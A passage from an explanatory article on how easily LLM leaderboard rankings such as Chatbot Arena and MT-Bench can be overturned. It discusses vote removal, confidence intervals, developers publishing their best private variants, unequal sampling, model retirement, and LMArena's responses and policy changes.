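Percentages of the whole dataset also exaggerate the contrast with MT-Bench, because most Arena votes involved neither of the leading models. The Arena data had an average of about 1,800 votes per model and MT-Bench about 1,100, so it is fairer to compare 2 removals in 1,800 with 92 in 1,100, which is still a large difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully designed questions explain it. But even with language models as judges, MT-Bench took 40 removals out of 2,400, so human expertise can't be the whole explanation.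 MT-Bench also ranked only six models, and its top two were further apart.

The small gap in ratings contributes more to this sensitivity than the rating method does. In a Bradley–Terry fit, removing a very surprising loss has up to twice the effect of removing a loss to an equal opponent, whereas a win rate treats all losses alike. That difference is too small to make a secure lead depend on two votes. Online Elo would do worse, because the order of the votes alone could move the ratings by more than the gap.

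Arena now gives extra weight to rarely compared pairs, which could make some votes even more influential. In the three-model example, this weighting raises the effect of removing one of A's losses to C from 4.6 points to about 11. The two studies didn't use this weighting, so their figures don't directly describe today's leaderboard.

### Requiring separate confidence intervals

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of a reversal, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, with ratios ranging from about 5 to 114. Flipping the results of about 2.5% of comparisons or fewer was enough in all seven datasets they tested, but adding comparisons, even up to 5% of the total, wasn't enough in five of them.

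The researchers measured this below the top of the rankings. On the Arena votes, they tested the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, where the number of removals rose from 2 to 19. We therefore can't infer from the factor of 13 how many votes it would take to establish a new leader.

Rankings based on confidence intervals can also change easily, because a tiny change can separate two intervals that barely overlap. Under Arena's old rule, models could share first place if their intervals overlapped. Huang and colleagues changed the group in first place by removing 29 Arena votes. On Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, they needed to remove only 25 votes to change the group, but 61 to swap the top two ratings.

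### The same test on average scores

Rankings based on pointwise averages change just as easily when models are nearly tied. Suppose A and B answer the same 500 prompts and A's average is 0.01 points higher on a ten-point scale, which is a total lead of 5 points. Removing one prompt on which A scored 9 and B scored 3 puts B ahead.

Averages can even be more sensitive to removing prompts than verdicts are. In the earlier example with 4,200 shared prompts, A's average was 0.1 points higher, so its total lead was 420 points. The difference between the two scores on a prompt had a standard deviation of 2. If the differences follow a bell curve, removing the 85 prompts where A leads by the most, about 2% of the total, erases that lead. If the organiser records only which answer scored higher, A wins 52% of the prompts, and erasing its lead takes about 170 removals. The average is easier to overturn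 because A leads by about 5 points on each of those 85 prompts, while a verdict counts as one win whatever the size of the lead.

### Removing a model from the pool

Pairwise ratings, unlike pointwise averages, depend on which models take part, so removing one model can reorder the others. Suppose an organiser compares every pair of three models 100 times:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 52–48 |
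| A against C | 60–40 |
| B against C | 70–30 |

Model B ranks first with 118 wins, ahead of model A with 112. If the organiser removes model C and its comparisons, A ranks first because it won 52 of its 100 comparisons with B.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested how easily a leaderboard changes by deleting the most influential model from each dataset. In the Arena votes, this removed 6.2% of the comparisons, and 28 of the 63 remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Most of the order stayed the same. Kendall's tau fell by only 0.03, which means that about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of models switched order. In MT-Bench, deleting one model removed 30% of the comparisons but didn't change the order of the others.

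Removing the models that took part in the most comparisons tended to change the rankings most. Some of the reordering on Arena probably came from losing votes rather than that particular model. Removing a random 6% of the votes would shift the gaps between models' scores by about a quarter of their standard error, enough to swap many closely ranked models.

### Publishing the best of several variants

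A developer can also choose which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They found that developers could test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous names, then publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, as it prepared to release Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

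If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, publishing only the highest rating overstates that variant's strength by about 15 points on average. This is because the highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero.

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing the highest rating |
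|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this gain, because it treats the published variant as if it were the only one tested.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary random error. That is correct, since with margins of about 21 points, two identical models would often differ by 17. But the concern remains, because a developer that always published the better of two such ratings would gain an average of about 6 points from random error alone.

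The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points, and elsewhere in the paper they mention gains of about 100. LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula used for the table gives about 14 points for those identical variants, which is much closer to LMArena's estimate. A gain of 11 to 14 points is still larger than the seven-point gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026.

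LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixed luck with real differences between variants. Suppose the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each rating has a standard error of 10. The highest rating will then average about 34 points above the variants' mean, with only about 7 of those points due to luck and the rest a real improvement. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

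An improvement on Arena may not carry over to the publicly released model. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the released version to the site.

New votes reduce the effect of luck on a variant's score, because they don't depend on the test result that led the developer to choose it. If a variant had 3,000 votes during testing and receives another 3,000 after release, counting them together halves the expected overestimate of its score, and counting only the new votes removes it.

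### Unequal sampling and retired models

Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Extra comparisons make a Bradley–Terry rating more precise, though they don't in themselves raise it. The developer also sees more of the questions that Arena's visitors ask.

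To test whether that information helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

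Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard but didn't improve its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. LMArena objected that this doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model as the judge. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to do better on Arena-style prompts without doing better on a general exam. It didn't test how much a leading developer, which already has plenty of other data, would gain.

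Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and LMArena replied that open models received 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because LMArena included models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be. Singh and colleagues counted those models separately, at 29.7%, so their total for open models is 38.6%.

Retiring models can distort the rankings if the prompts change afterwards. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at other languages would have had little chance to benefit from this change. Voters' rising standards matter less because they affect both answers in a comparison.

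The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of prompt. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% on the other. The first 1,000 comparisons used mostly the prompts that suited B, and the next 1,000 used mostly the others. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided most of the later losses. B and C ranked higher than when all four models stayed, and A and D ranked lower. The researchers chose large differences between the two kinds of prompt, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirements changed Arena's ranking.

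### Arena's later rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private result, limit how many variants a developer can test at once, sample models more fairly, retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, and list all retired models. LMArena denied favouring large developers. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants if the site had capacity.

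LMArena did change some rules. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Under a late-2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena applies a similar label to any released model it tested anonymously, but the rules don't specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label.

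Developers can still test several variants, withdraw an unreleased one and keep its results private. The "preliminary" label warns readers about a score, but the policy doesn't require Arena to discard the votes from before release. Arena can discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Its changelog gives no reason for the change.

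Organised or careless voting can also shift rankings. Arena's defences include keeping the models anonymous and applying the vote filters described earlier. Researchers have also proposed requiring voters to log in and limiting how quickly they can vote.
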